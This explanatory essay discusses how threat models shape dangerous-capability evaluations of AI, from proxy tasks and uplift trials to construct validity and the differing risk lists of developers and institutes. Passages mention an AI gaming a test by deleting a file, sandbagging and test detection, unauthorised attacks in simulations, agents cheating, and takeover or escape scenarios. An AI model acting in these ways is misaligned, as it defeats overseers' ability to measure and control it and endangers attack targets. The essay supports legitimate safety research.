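# How threat-model assumptions shape what dangerous-capability evaluations measure

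## What dangerous-capability evaluations and threat models are

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Evaluators might put a model inside a copy of a company's network and see how many machines it can take over. Or they might ask people with no biology training to write a laboratory protocol, half of them with the model's help and half with only a search engine. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) covers harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or comparable political disruption.

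Developers need these tests because a model picks up skills in training, including some they never planned, and testing is a better way to discover those skills afterwards than waiting for accidents. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe an evidence dilemma in which developers have to prepare for severe harms before anyone has clear evidence of the capabilities behind them.

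Evaluators have to imagine how a catastrophe could happen before they can test for it. This account, called a threat model, specifies who or what causes the harm, by what steps, with what resources, and what the AI adds. Evaluators who picture a lone amateur with a chatbot will build a different test from those who picture a state weapons laboratory, and the same AI model may look harmless on one test and dangerous on the other.

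### Who runs the tests, and what depends on them

AI companies test their own models. Shevlane and colleagues think nothing can replace this internal testing, because a company's staff know how the model works and have deeper access to it than outsiders. The researchers also want outside auditors, and several kinds now exist.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built up a government testing team since November 2023. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. AISI is much better funded. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts its government backing at £360 million, compared with about $10 million for CAISI this year. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had still completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026,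 including some on unreleased models, and developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Outside government, the non-profit METR, which grew out of ARC Evals, focuses on what models can do on their own. Contractors such as Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) build and run tests for others.

In Shevlane and colleagues' scheme, developers use the results to decide whether to start or continue training a model, whether and how to release it, and how tightly to guard it against theft. Many developers have published a safety framework, a policy that links tested capabilities to safeguards. Missing a dangerous ability can give anyone with an account access to it, while a test that is too strict keeps a useful model off the market and makes people stop believing the next warning.

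Governments mostly rely on companies to consent to testing. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Britain's AI minister has defended voluntary testing without ruling out a law. The American system is officially voluntary, though Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it de facto licensing. In August 2026 the White House settled the details of its tests for hacking ability, but an official would not immediately say what they would measure, according to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the administration declined to release key documents on the framework. The public therefore cannot check which threat model those tests assume.

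### The parts of a threat model

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, work through a single case that will serve here too. They wrote the paper at Pattern Labs, so it reflects a practitioner's view of the job. A decision-maker has to rule on whether an AI system may go on the market, and worries that it would let software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. Their assumptions fill in the six parts of a threat model roughly like this:

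- The actor is a software developer employed at, say, a water utility.
- The developer's starting resources are ordinary programming skill, some knowledge of the plant, and a place inside its network.
- The steps are to produce malicious code, run it on a machine within reach, move from there to machines that matter more, and do damage.
- The bottleneck, meaning the step that most limits whether the harm can come about, is the move from machine to machine. Security specialists call it lateral movement.
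- The harm is wiped servers, and whatever stops working when they go.
- The AI adds the attacking skill that this person lacks.

A pathway is one specific sequence of steps from a model's capability to a harm, and a threat model may contain several. Gekker and colleagues also use the narrower term "risk scenario" for a threat model that specifies details such as the target and time frame. In one of their scenarios, a security expert uses AI to help write malware as good as Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and aims it at a nuclear reactor out of personal resentment.

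The actor in a threat model can also be the AI system itself. Shah and colleagues separate misuse, where a user sets out to do harm, from misalignment, where the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. A threat model for misalignment has the same parts, except that the starting resources are whatever access the developer has given the system.

How much danger a model adds depends partly on the resources an actor starts with. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, pictures each actor on a ladder below a gate, the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for that actor. The actor's money, expertise, materials and staff are rungs already in place, and AI can add some of the missing ones. A model can explain uranium enrichment but cannot supply centrifuges, so its explanation does little for a novice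 but might considerably help a state with a civilian nuclear industry. On this view, even an impressive skill is a dangerous capability only if it weakens a real constraint on a credible pathway to harm.

### From an imagined pathway to a score

In the standard workflow, evaluators first imagine a pathway to harm and pick a capability it requires. They then build a safe task that stands in for that capability, get the model's best performance on the task, compare the score with a threshold, and act on the result.

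Before any of this, Gekker and colleagues settle what decision the test will serve. In their example, experts will read the results, and the decision-maker cares only about the coming year and about infrastructure within its own jurisdiction. These details already rule out some threats. For example, a state with no nuclear plants has no reason to test for attacks on them.

Gekker and colleagues next limit the pathway to insiders (employees of the infrastructure operators in every sector), though the decision-maker could worry about any developer anywhere.

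Evaluators then choose which capability to test. According to Gekker and colleagues, the useful candidates remove a bottleneck, take over the hardest part of the work, or let an attacker operate at a much larger scale. The insider can already program and already works at the target, so evaluators can exclude general programming and researching the target from outside. That leaves moving laterally through the network while still being able to run malicious code. If the decision-maker had been worried about outsiders, evaluators would also have needed to consider breaking in, since a model that was excellent at it could have passed a suite that tested only lateral movement.

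Evaluators cannot let a model attack a working water utility, so they use a proxy task, which is a safe and measurable task that stands in for the dangerous one. For the insider, the proxy might be an attack on a mock network protected by the security products that infrastructure operators in the state have to use. Proxies in biology are often further from the real task. Shah and colleagues note that evaluators cannot watch an amateur build a bioweapon, but can check whether a model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. Even a good proxy involves awkward choices. If the task is to find a flaw in a piece of software, a model with internet access may look the flaw up, but removing that access means the test no longer resembles the situation of a real attacker, who is online.

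Elicitation means trying to draw out a model's best performance through better prompts, extra training, tools and more computing time. It can greatly change the result. Shah and colleagues cite 2024 work in which Glazunov and Brand raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times, partly by giving the model tools and letting it reason step by step. More recently, AISI found that raising the usual caps on computing time changes both a model's measured capability and how fast the field appears to progress.

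How much effort an evaluation needs depends on the actor in the threat model. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's account of practice among large developers, recommends matching what relevant adversaries could realistically do. A well-funded group might retrain a stolen model to remove its refusals, whereas a disgruntled programmer at a water company will probably paste in a jailbreak prompt from a web forum. Shah and colleagues concede that how far to go remains an open question, since further improvement is always possible.

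The score is then compared with a threshold, which is the level of capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. In the running example, the decision-maker sets the threshold. Gekker and colleagues put theirs at code that moves through the network and causes damage, for example by wiping the server it runs on, in 10% of attempts. They do not derive the 10%, which is fine for an illustration, but in a real evaluation much would depend on that number. They say that a threshold is usable if evaluators can measure it without much trouble, experts can agree on whether a model has crossed it, and there is a reason to think that crossing it makes the imagined harm more likely. Any debate about where to set the threshold should happen before the test. Because evaluators cannot test constantly, developers also set a lower warning level, so that they have time to prepare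 safeguards before a model reaches the actual threshold.

Finally, the developer decides how to act on the score. If the score is high, the developer can restrict access, add safeguards, delay release or test more closely. If it is low, developers usually infer, as Shah and colleagues describe it, that serious misuse is implausible because the model lacks the necessary ability, and that no safeguards are required. That inference depends on several assumptions as well as the score.

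### Four kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest kind of evaluation. The model picks answers from a list or writes free answers for a human to mark. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark uses multiple-choice questions to measure how much hazardous knowledge a model has. Such a test can establish little else, and it measures knowledge imperfectly. Gekker and colleagues point out that a model can reach the right answer by guessing or by elimination, while a model that gets 90% of a procedure right but makes a mistake at the end scores zero. Question sets are more useful to developers for comparing models. The Frontier Model Forum explains that a company may clear a new model by showing that it consistently scores below an older one already judged safe.

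In an agent task, evaluators connect the model to tools such as a command line or a browser, and it attempts something that the pathway requires. Many cyber tests borrow from capture-the-flag contests, in which competitors break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Such a task can show whether the model is able to carry out a step by itself. The scoring depends on the threat model. Only complete success counts if the fear is an AI acting alone, but success on one part also counts if the fear is a human attacker who needs help with that part. Agent tasks can also measure the wrong thing. Several groups have tested models on a contest that includes some puzzles with little connection to security, such as searching a maze. Another test scored a system on how well it reproduced a file's contents, and the system earned a nearly perfect score by deleting the file and outputting nothing.

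Human uplift trials measure uplift, which is how much better an actor does at a harmful task with the model than with the tools already available. One group gets the model and another gets only conventional resources. A result for one task does not necessarily hold for the next step. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet alone. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether participants completed a multi-stage task.

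End-to-end simulations test a large part of a pathway in one run, sometimes with human participants and sometimes with the model alone. In cybersecurity, evaluators build a cyber range, a practice network where an attack takes many linked steps. In spring 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish. A simulation can show whether the steps work together, and evaluators don't have to identify the bottleneck correctly in advance. Narrower tests are weaker in this respect because a model may fail at the step experts picked and still help an attacker in some way they never examined. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that end-to-end studies cost so much that developers may not be able to run them for every model. It also acknowledges that the organisers give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials,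 all of which a real attacker would have to find.

### Capability, propensity and marginal risk

All of these tests are designed to measure what a model can do. To measure propensity, or what a model tends to do, evaluators instead put the model in a situation where it could misbehave and watch. For example, AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on targets through their software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

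A human attacker brings the bad intention, so the model needs only the ability to cause harm and refusals weak enough to get around. An AI acting on its own needs both the ability and the intention. Shevlane and colleagues propose the cautious rule that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. A developer who follows this rule deliberately sets aside how likely misuse or misalignment is, so a high capability score is not an estimate of the chance of disaster.

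In practice the two are hard to separate. A low score can mean that the model was unable to do the task, refused to do it, or deliberately underperformed (known as sandbagging). Removing the safeguards before a test deals with refusals, but not necessarily with sandbagging.

Evaluators also have to decide what to compare the model with. Gekker and colleagues distinguish absolute risk, which comes directly from the AI system, from marginal risk, which is the increase over what other technology and public information already make possible. They also define residual risk, which is what remains if the safeguards hold. Suppose that 6 in 100 untrained insiders could carry out the attack with a search engine and existing hacking tools, and 10 in 100 could with the model. The absolute figure is 10 in 100 and the marginal figure is 4 in 100. The 10% threshold in the running example is absolute because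 it counts how often the system's code works, not how many developers would have managed without it. Turning it into a marginal threshold would require a control group.

Developers and governments mostly say they care about the marginal figure. Shah and colleagues define capability thresholds by how much a model helps an actor relative to existing tools, and AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* describes its uplift studies as a way to assess models' counterfactual impact on bad actors. However, the figure depends on the baseline. If the control group can use last year's AI models as well as a search engine, the measured uplift will probably shrink, even though the new model is just as capable.

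## How a theory gets into a measurement

A low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation is reassuring only to someone who accepts several assumptions that the evaluators did not check. In the water-utility example, that person must accept, among other things, that the likely attacker is an insider, that moving between machines is the hard part of the attack, and that the mock network resembles a real one. Philosophers call a measurement theory-laden when its design or meaning depends on a prior theory.

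Every instrument depends on theory in at least a mild sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) gives the example of a nurse using a mercury thermometer. The nurse sees only the height of a column of liquid and needs a theory about how mercury responds to heat to turn that height into 39°C. If the theory is right, the reading is too. Other writers have made stronger claims about theory and observation, some of which matter more for AI evaluations than others.

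### Duhem: hypotheses face tests in groups

The French physicist Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argued that physicists can never test a hypothesis by itself, because they need other assumptions to derive a prediction from it. In one of his examples, Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault measured the two speeds and found that light is slower in water. Arago, who had proposed the experiment, seems to have thought that such a result would refute the projectile theory for good. Duhem disagreed, because Newton's prediction also depended on assumptions about how water attracts and repels the projectiles, and those might have been wrong instead. Foucault had shown that either the projectile hypothesis or at least one of these other assumptions was wrong, but not which.

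A failed prediction leaves open which assumption is wrong. Some philosophers have taken Duhem to mean that a scientist can therefore always save a favourite hypothesis by adjusting something else. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that this doesn't follow, because every adjustment that would save the hypothesis may conflict with other evidence.

Suppose a model fails to spread through the mock network. It may lack the skill, but the evaluators may also have given it poor tools, or the network may have a quirk that no real plant shares. Evaluators who conclude that the model lacks the skill may well be right, but they are assuming that the tools were good enough and that the network was realistic.

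Duhem also distinguished experiments that test a theory from experiments that only apply one. Someone who measures a battery's voltage in order to light a bulb relies on electrical theory without testing it, and Duhem saw nothing wrong with that. Most dangerous-capability evaluations are applications in this sense, because evaluators use a threat model to decide what to measure, and the result is not evidence for or against it. For example, an AI model's passing every lateral-movement task doesn't show that insiders are the people to worry about. But physicists had good independent evidence for electrical theory, whereas threat models mostly describe catastrophes that have never happened.

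### Hanson and Kuhn: what observers see and record

Hanson (1965), in *Patterns of Discovery*, imagines two astronomers watching the dawn together. Tycho Brahe believes that the sun circles the earth, and Johannes Kepler believes that the earth moves and the sun stays still. Hanson argues that they see different things. Tycho sees the sun set off on its daily journey, while Kepler sees the horizon turn away from a fixed star, and neither man interprets what he sees in a separate step. Hanson calls seeing "theory-laden" in this sense. He also insists that in another sense they see the same thing, since both are looking at a bright disc above the horizon and their sketches of it could be identical.

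Thomas Kuhn went further, inferring that scientists with conflicting theories don't have the same visual experiences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he drew on an experiment in which the psychologists Bruner and Postman briefly showed people trick playing cards, such as a black four of hearts. People reported seeing ordinary cards, and described the trick ones correctly only after repeated exposures. Kuhn's conclusion seems too strong, since the subjects did eventually notice the trick cards. And although the chemists Priestley and Lavoisier disagreed about what burning is, they reported the same water levels when they ran the same test on a gas.

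Kuhn thought that an observer's theory affects which quantities they pay attention to. A follower of Aristotle watching a pendulum would have recorded the stone's weight, its starting height, and the time it took to come to rest. Galileo cared about the radius, the angle and the time per swing. The Aristotelian could have measured all three of his quantities correctly and still had none of the numbers Galileo needed.

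AI evaluators can differ in the same way. A team that worries about human attackers might save the working attack code and ignore that the model switched off a security log along the way. A team that worries about an AI system acting on its own could treat the disabled log as the main finding. The omission can be corrected if someone kept the raw record. *Terminal obsession*, a critical discussion of Hanson and Kuhn, describes "winding back", which lets scientists control and eliminate the influence of any particular theoretical term. For an evaluation, that would mean going back from the score to the full list of commands the model ran, which outsiders can't do if the team published only the score.

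A theory-laden measurement can still contradict the theory behind it. Robert Millikan assumed that electric charge comes in units of a single size when he designed his oil-drop experiment, but the charges he measured could have proved him wrong. Albert Michelson set out to measure the earth's speed through the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. He found no sign of the expected effect, and physicists later took his result as evidence that there was no aether. Likewise, an evaluator who is sure that models can't move through a network can test one and find that it does.

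Expectations can do harm when researchers use them to choose which data to keep. Millikan wrote "Publish" beside his measurements of one oil drop, then calculated a charge that didn't match his other results and left the drop out without publishing a reason. Evaluators risk doing the same if they look for bugs only in the runs that surprised them.

### Construct validity: measuring what nobody can observe

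Psychologists have a problem closer to that of AI evaluators, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. They use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is said to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to investigate it.

Sometimes a tester can compare scores with the outcome they are meant to predict. An employer can give applicants a puzzle with blocks and later see whether the high scorers turn out to be better workers. But no single outcome settles whether someone is prone to anxiety. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have an even harder problem, since they can't let people try to cause a pandemic and see who succeeds.

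Cronbach and Meehl propose writing down how the hidden quality should relate to other things, then checking whether it does. They call these expected relations a nomological network. If a test measures proneness to anxiety, for example, its scores should rise with other people's ratings of how tense someone is, and with how much the person's palms sweat under the threat of failing an exam. The scores should have little to do with social class, because a correlation there would suggest that the test measures academic ambition instead. If a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test or in the theory, which is Duhem's problem again. If many predictions about very different situations succeed, both the test and the theory become more credible.

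A test can even become more reliable than the judgement that first supported it. People first judged hot and cold roughly, by touch, and they accepted the thermometer partly because its readings matched what they felt. It then proved far more consistent than touch, and people now trust the thermometer when the two disagree.

Cronbach and Meehl require public steps of inference and predictions that can fail, and they warn that "rationalization is not construct validation". A plausible story about why a biology quiz should track the danger of a bioweapon would not meet their standard.

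They also think that people with different theories cannot validate a test together. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. "Dangerous capability" is a term like this. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for measuring such capabilities in language models, acknowledges that defining the term requires a threat model, and commits to one adversary. Someone who fears a different adversary could accept all its results and still deny that they measure dangerous capability.

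For Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and to the actions people base on it, and a test has none by itself. The same quiz could therefore be valid for ranking two AI models and invalid for clearing one of them for release. Messick describes two ways in which an interpretation goes wrong:

- The test is too narrow and misses part of what it should measure (construct underrepresentation). A written biology test that ignores laboratory skill has this fault if the evaluators want to know who could make a pathogen.
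- The scores also respond to something irrelevant (construct-irrelevant variance). A science test with difficult prose marks down poor readers, and a reading test is too easy for anyone who already knows the passage.

Messick counts the social consequences of testing as part of validity, but he separates the harm caused by flawed measurement from the harm that follows an accurate result. A company therefore cannot treat lost money or a delayed product launch as evidence that the evaluators were wrong.

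*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) applies these ideas to language models. The problem of the familiar passage is much larger for these models, because their training data may include the test questions. Freiesleben recommends designing the network before the benchmark, and suspecting the benchmark first when theory and scores conflict, since benchmark design is still immature. His worked example is reasoning, and psychologists have a well-supported theory of how reasoning relates to memory and other abilities. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have no comparable theory to borrow, so they have to use a threat model instead.

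### Three points where the threat model enters

A threat model affects which capability evaluators test, how they build the proxy task, and what they take the score to show.

Evaluators who fear human attackers want to know whether a model can supply a dangerous skill. *PropensityBench* (2025) instead addresses the risk that the AI agent itself will do harm. It gives the agent simulated versions of dangerous tools and measures how likely the agent is to misuse them under pressure, such as a shortage of time or resources. Because the test supplies the dangerous ability, the results don't show whether the model would have had it anyway.

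The design of a proxy task can build in assumptions about the user. Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model can help a novice rescue a failed laboratory procedure. They write a clear description of the symptoms and ask the model for the cause. This assumes a novice who notices the right symptoms and can describe them. The same model might score much lower if real novices described their own failures.

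Suppose 1,000 people attempt an attack that has three stages. Without AI, 10% of them can get the knowledge, 5% have the hands-on skill and 20% can acquire the materials. A well-run trial then shows that AI raises the share who can get the knowledge from 10% to 50% and leaves the other two shares unchanged. How much this increases the danger depends on how the stages combine.

| How the stages combine | Success without AI | Success with AI | Change |
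|---|---|---|---|
| They multiply | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001 | 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.005 | Fivefold rise |
| The weakest stage sets the limit | 0.05 | 0.05 | None |

Multiplying is correct if success at each stage is independent of success at the others. One person in the 1,000 then gets through all three stages without AI, and five do with it. The weakest-stage rule is correct if the same people tend to be good at everything, so that the 50 with the hands-on skill are all among the 100 who could find the knowledge and the 200 who could get the materials. All 50 succeed without AI, and the 400 more people who get the knowledge from AI can't use it because they lack the hands-on skill.

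One analyst can therefore report a fivefold increase in risk and another no increase, even though they agree about every number in the trial. The analyst who reports no increase is describing the more dangerous world, because 50 people succeed there, compared with only five in the other. The case where the stages multiply is more worrying to someone who cares about marginal risk, but less worrying to someone who cares about absolute risk.

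Evaluators could investigate this dispute empirically by finding the 50 people with the hands-on skill and counting how many already have the knowledge without AI. The count should be about five if the stages multiply and all 50 if the weakest stage sets the limit. The true number is probably somewhere between. In biology, the results described earlier, with large gains in protocol writing but no significant gain in the laboratory, are at least consistent with a weakest stage that AI had not yet strengthened.

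When evaluators can't settle such a question, they can work out the result under each assumption and see whether it changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar strategy in black-hole astronomy, where researchers compare their data with specific alternatives to the theory they used to process it. In the invented attack, doubling the hands-on success rate from 5% to 10% would double overall success under either rule. Both analysts would therefore find a trial of hands-on skill informative, but they will still disagree about a trial of knowledge.

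### The look-up table

Even people who share a threat model need further assumptions to predict from a test what a model will do elsewhere. Most evaluations are black-box: evaluators give the model inputs and read its outputs without examining its internals. Two deliberately unrealistic cases show how little evaluators can conclude from such a test alone.

A model that answers every question in a bioweapons evaluation correctly could be a look-up table that stores only those questions and their answers. An attacker who asked it anything else would get nothing. A model that fails every question could contain a component that detects the test and sends its questions to a harmless sub-model, while everyone else gets the model's full ability. The test outputs alone can't rule out either possibility. Without further assumptions, neither a high score nor a low one supports any conclusion about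 inputs outside the test.

Everyone rejects the idea that current models are look-up tables, partly because of a theory about how models work and generalise that they rarely state. Two researchers with different theories can draw opposite conclusions from the same score, and another test of the same kind won't resolve their disagreement. This is a problem for developers who hope that experiments on real models will settle theoretical disputes about risk.

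The best reply is that the extra assumptions can be modest and easy to check. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* concedes that no finite set of answers can exclude a table. Knowing the program's size can exclude one, because a table has to grow with every question it covers, while a program that works out the answers stays the same length. Suppose evaluators generate questions from a template with 20 blanks and ten options for each. That gives 10<sup>20</sup> possible questions, and a table with one byte per answer would fill 100 million terabytes. A one-terabyte model could store at most one answer in 100 million. If it does well on a hundred questions drawn at random after its training ended, it is almost certainly not looking up the answers.

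A real model may have memorised some procedures and work out others. Cronbach and Meehl argue that if coaching raises pupils' test scores but doesn't improve their schoolwork, the test was a poor measure of intellectual ability. Evaluators can likewise check whether a model that does well on a quiz also does well on quite different tasks.

The reply works much better for high scores than for low ones. A component that recognises tests could be tiny, so even a small model could contain one. A model that sandbags on one task could also sandbag on a hundred others. To trust a low score, evaluators need some reason to think the model performed as well as it could, which they might get by training it on the task or examining its internals.

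## How the list of tested dangers was chosen

Developers and governments have settled on a fairly short list of dangers to test for. It nearly always includes biological weapons and some form of AI acting outside human control, and it usually includes cyberattack. These entries come largely from two older arguments about how a catastrophe could happen, though practical considerations also affected which parts of those arguments people tested.

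### Two arguments about catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued at length in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a very capable AI system with the wrong goal would have a reason to take power for itself, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere. He also named six skills that would let it succeed: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, making money and improving its own intelligence.

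Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a slower failure in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). In it, people train AI systems on goals they can measure, such as reducing reported crimes, and society gradually gets better at pursuing those goals than what it wanted. Training might also produce systems that seek influence because it helps them score well, and these systems could behave well until humans could no longer recover from a breakdown.

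In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the argument into premises and put a probability on each. Roughly, the first premises are that people will be able to build AI systems that plan, understand their own situation and outperform humans at tasks that bring power, and will have strong incentives to do so. The remaining premises are that safe versions will be much harder to make than unsafe ones that are still attractive to use, that some of the unsafe ones will seek power and succeed on a scale that disempowers humanity, and that this will be an existential catastrophe. A capability test gives evidence mostly about whether such systems exist yet and whether they could succeed, and almost none about whether they would try.

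The other argument is about how many people have the skills to cause a pandemic. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, argued in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that if scientists identify a virus capable of causing a pandemic and publish its genome, thousands of people with laboratory training could assemble it from synthetic DNA. On this view, the small number of people with the skills has partly protected the world. If one capable person in 100,000 made an attempt in a given year, there would be about one attempt a century with 1,000 capable people and about one a year with 100,000. An AI model that taught the missing skills could therefore greatly increase the danger without changing anybody's intentions.

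### From arguments to capabilities to tests

Shevlane and colleagues turned these worries into nine capabilities that evaluators could look for in a model:

- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- weapons acquisition, which includes giving usable instructions for a bioweapon
- long-horizon planning
- AI development
- situational awareness, meaning that the model knows what it is and whether it is being tested
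- self-proliferation, meaning that the model can escape, earn money, buy computing power and run other AI systems

Most of the capabilities on the list would help a human attacker as well as a misaligned AI. Situational awareness is there mainly because it would help a misaligned model evade oversight.

Five of Bostrom's six skills have a close counterpart here, and the sixth, making money, is part of self-proliferation. This doesn't prove that the researchers worked from Bostrom's list, since anyone who wonders how an AI could take power will probably think of hacking. The links to Carlsmith and Christiano are more direct. Shevlane and colleagues cite Carlsmith when they count the disempowerment of governments and publics among extreme harms, and Christiano is one of the paper's authors. The paper also partly organised work that had already begun. Christiano was then at the Alignment Research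 Center, whose evaluations team had already tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. According to OpenAI, outside testers also checked before GPT-4's release whether it could help with weapons and whether it posed cyber risks.

The list doesn't cover every danger in the original arguments. Shevlane and colleagues left out structural risks, which depend especially heavily on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals less about them. That excludes much of Christiano's slow failure, in which society pursues measurable substitutes for what people want and no single model need do anything dramatic. They also left out generally useful skills such as understanding text, although these matter for both misuse and misalignment. They expected the worst scenarios to combine several capabilities, which is easy to overlook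 when each capability is listed and tested separately.

Mary Phuong, another of the paper's authors, then led a team at Google DeepMind that built tests in four areas and tried them on the company's Gemini 1.0 models. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) covered persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, and self-reasoning, which is a model's ability to reason about and modify its own setup. The team divided long tasks into milestones to measure how far a model got even when it failed. They found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. None of the four areas was dedicated to political strategy, weapons acquisition or AI development.

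The dangers also became narrower as researchers turned arguments into tests. Bostrom imagined an AI manipulating its way to power over a whole society. Shevlane and colleagues wrote of shaping people's beliefs and promoting narratives. One early test at Google DeepMind was a game called Make-me-say, in which the model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. A model's skill at this game could differ greatly from its ability to win an election.

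### What the lists cover now

OpenAI has two lists of dangers. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three kinds of capability that the company tracks and prepares safeguards for, and five more in a research category, which it studies without setting thresholds. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is meant to meet California and European Union law and has four risk categories. OpenAI (2026) still calls the earlier framework the foundation of its approach. In August, after a security incident and early signs that a coming model might reach its highest cyber threshold, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still has the same three tracked categories.

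Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* covers four threat models. Google DeepMind's entry in the table below comes from the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, and AISI's comes from the institute's 2025 research agenda. The EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to comply with the AI Act. METR (2025) wrote an example framework for developers that covers the Code's four main risks and adds a search for any others that a particular model might pose. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's seven areas come from *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

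| List | Weapons | Cyberattack | Manipulation | AI acting or improving by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological as research | Yes | No | Self-improvement; replication, long-range autonomy, sandbagging and undermining safeguards as research |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Yes | Yes, exploratory | Loss of control |
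| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Yes | Yes | AI research; misalignment |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological, with known and novel weapons separate | No | No | Sabotage; automated research |
| EU Code of Practice | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Yes | Yes | Loss of control |
| AISI | Chemical and biological | Yes | Yes | Autonomous systems |
| Liu and colleagues | Biological and chemical | Yes | Yes | Deception; AI research; self-replication; collusion |

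Political strategy, one of the original nine capabilities, is no longer a separate entry anywhere in the table.

### How similar evidence produced different lists

The organisations behind these lists read much of the same research and test models of similar ability, yet they disagree about cyberattack and manipulation, and about how to divide up autonomy. Part of the explanation is that they set different bars for how bad a harm must be:

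- For its legal framework, OpenAI includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.
- For its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- Anthropic has in mind existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

A cyberattack that closed a country's hospitals for a week and cost $5 billion would easily meet the lowest threshold. It would not meet OpenAI's higher one unless thousands of people died or suffered grave injuries, and it would probably not meet Anthropic's either. This may be why Anthropic leaves cyberattack off its list of priority threat models and has a threat intelligence team watch for it instead. Anthropic does consider hacking in its sabotage threat model, but there the attacker is the AI itself,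 which might use its access to an organisation's code to plant vulnerabilities and exploit them.

OpenAI's higher threshold for harm also counts only deaths, injuries and financial losses, whereas Shevlane and colleagues included serious erosion of public discourse as an extreme harm. Their definition gives evaluators a reason to test for persuasion that OpenAI's does not, even if the evaluators agree about how persuasive models are.

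Organisations also disagree about how to classify self-replication. OpenAI moved it out of its tracked categories because it considered the threat model too immature. Anthropic treats a model's escape and independent operation as one of eight sabotage pathways. Liu and colleagues give self-replication its own heading, and in February 2026 they added a scenario in which the model faces repeated threats of termination.

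Even when two lists include the same danger, the tests for it may have little in common. OpenAI worries that AI research could speed up so much that people can no longer oversee it. One sign that a model has reached OpenAI's highest threshold would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Liu and colleagues also list uncontrolled AI research, but their tests include whether agents pick up unsafe shortcuts from their own memories or reuse malicious tools, and a model could pass them and still speed up research enormously.

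The label "loss of control" is just as loose. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by an outside evaluator, includes a loss-of-control benchmark that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. (The tracker does not list cyberattack among its four catastrophic risks.) OpenAI's legal framework defines the top tier of the same risk as a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can reliably avoid detection. A model that met this definition might cheat very rarely. Because lists can use the same label for different things, their agreement is weaker evidence of a shared threat model than the table suggests.

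### Anthropic's criteria

In an appendix to its risk report, Anthropic explains why it chose some threat models over others. It argues that it can develop better safeguards by concentrating on a few risks than by spreading its effort over many, and it hopes that some of those safeguards will also work against other risks. Its criteria are likely damage, a clear role for AI, a check against history, and some additional factors, mostly the side benefits of working on a threat.

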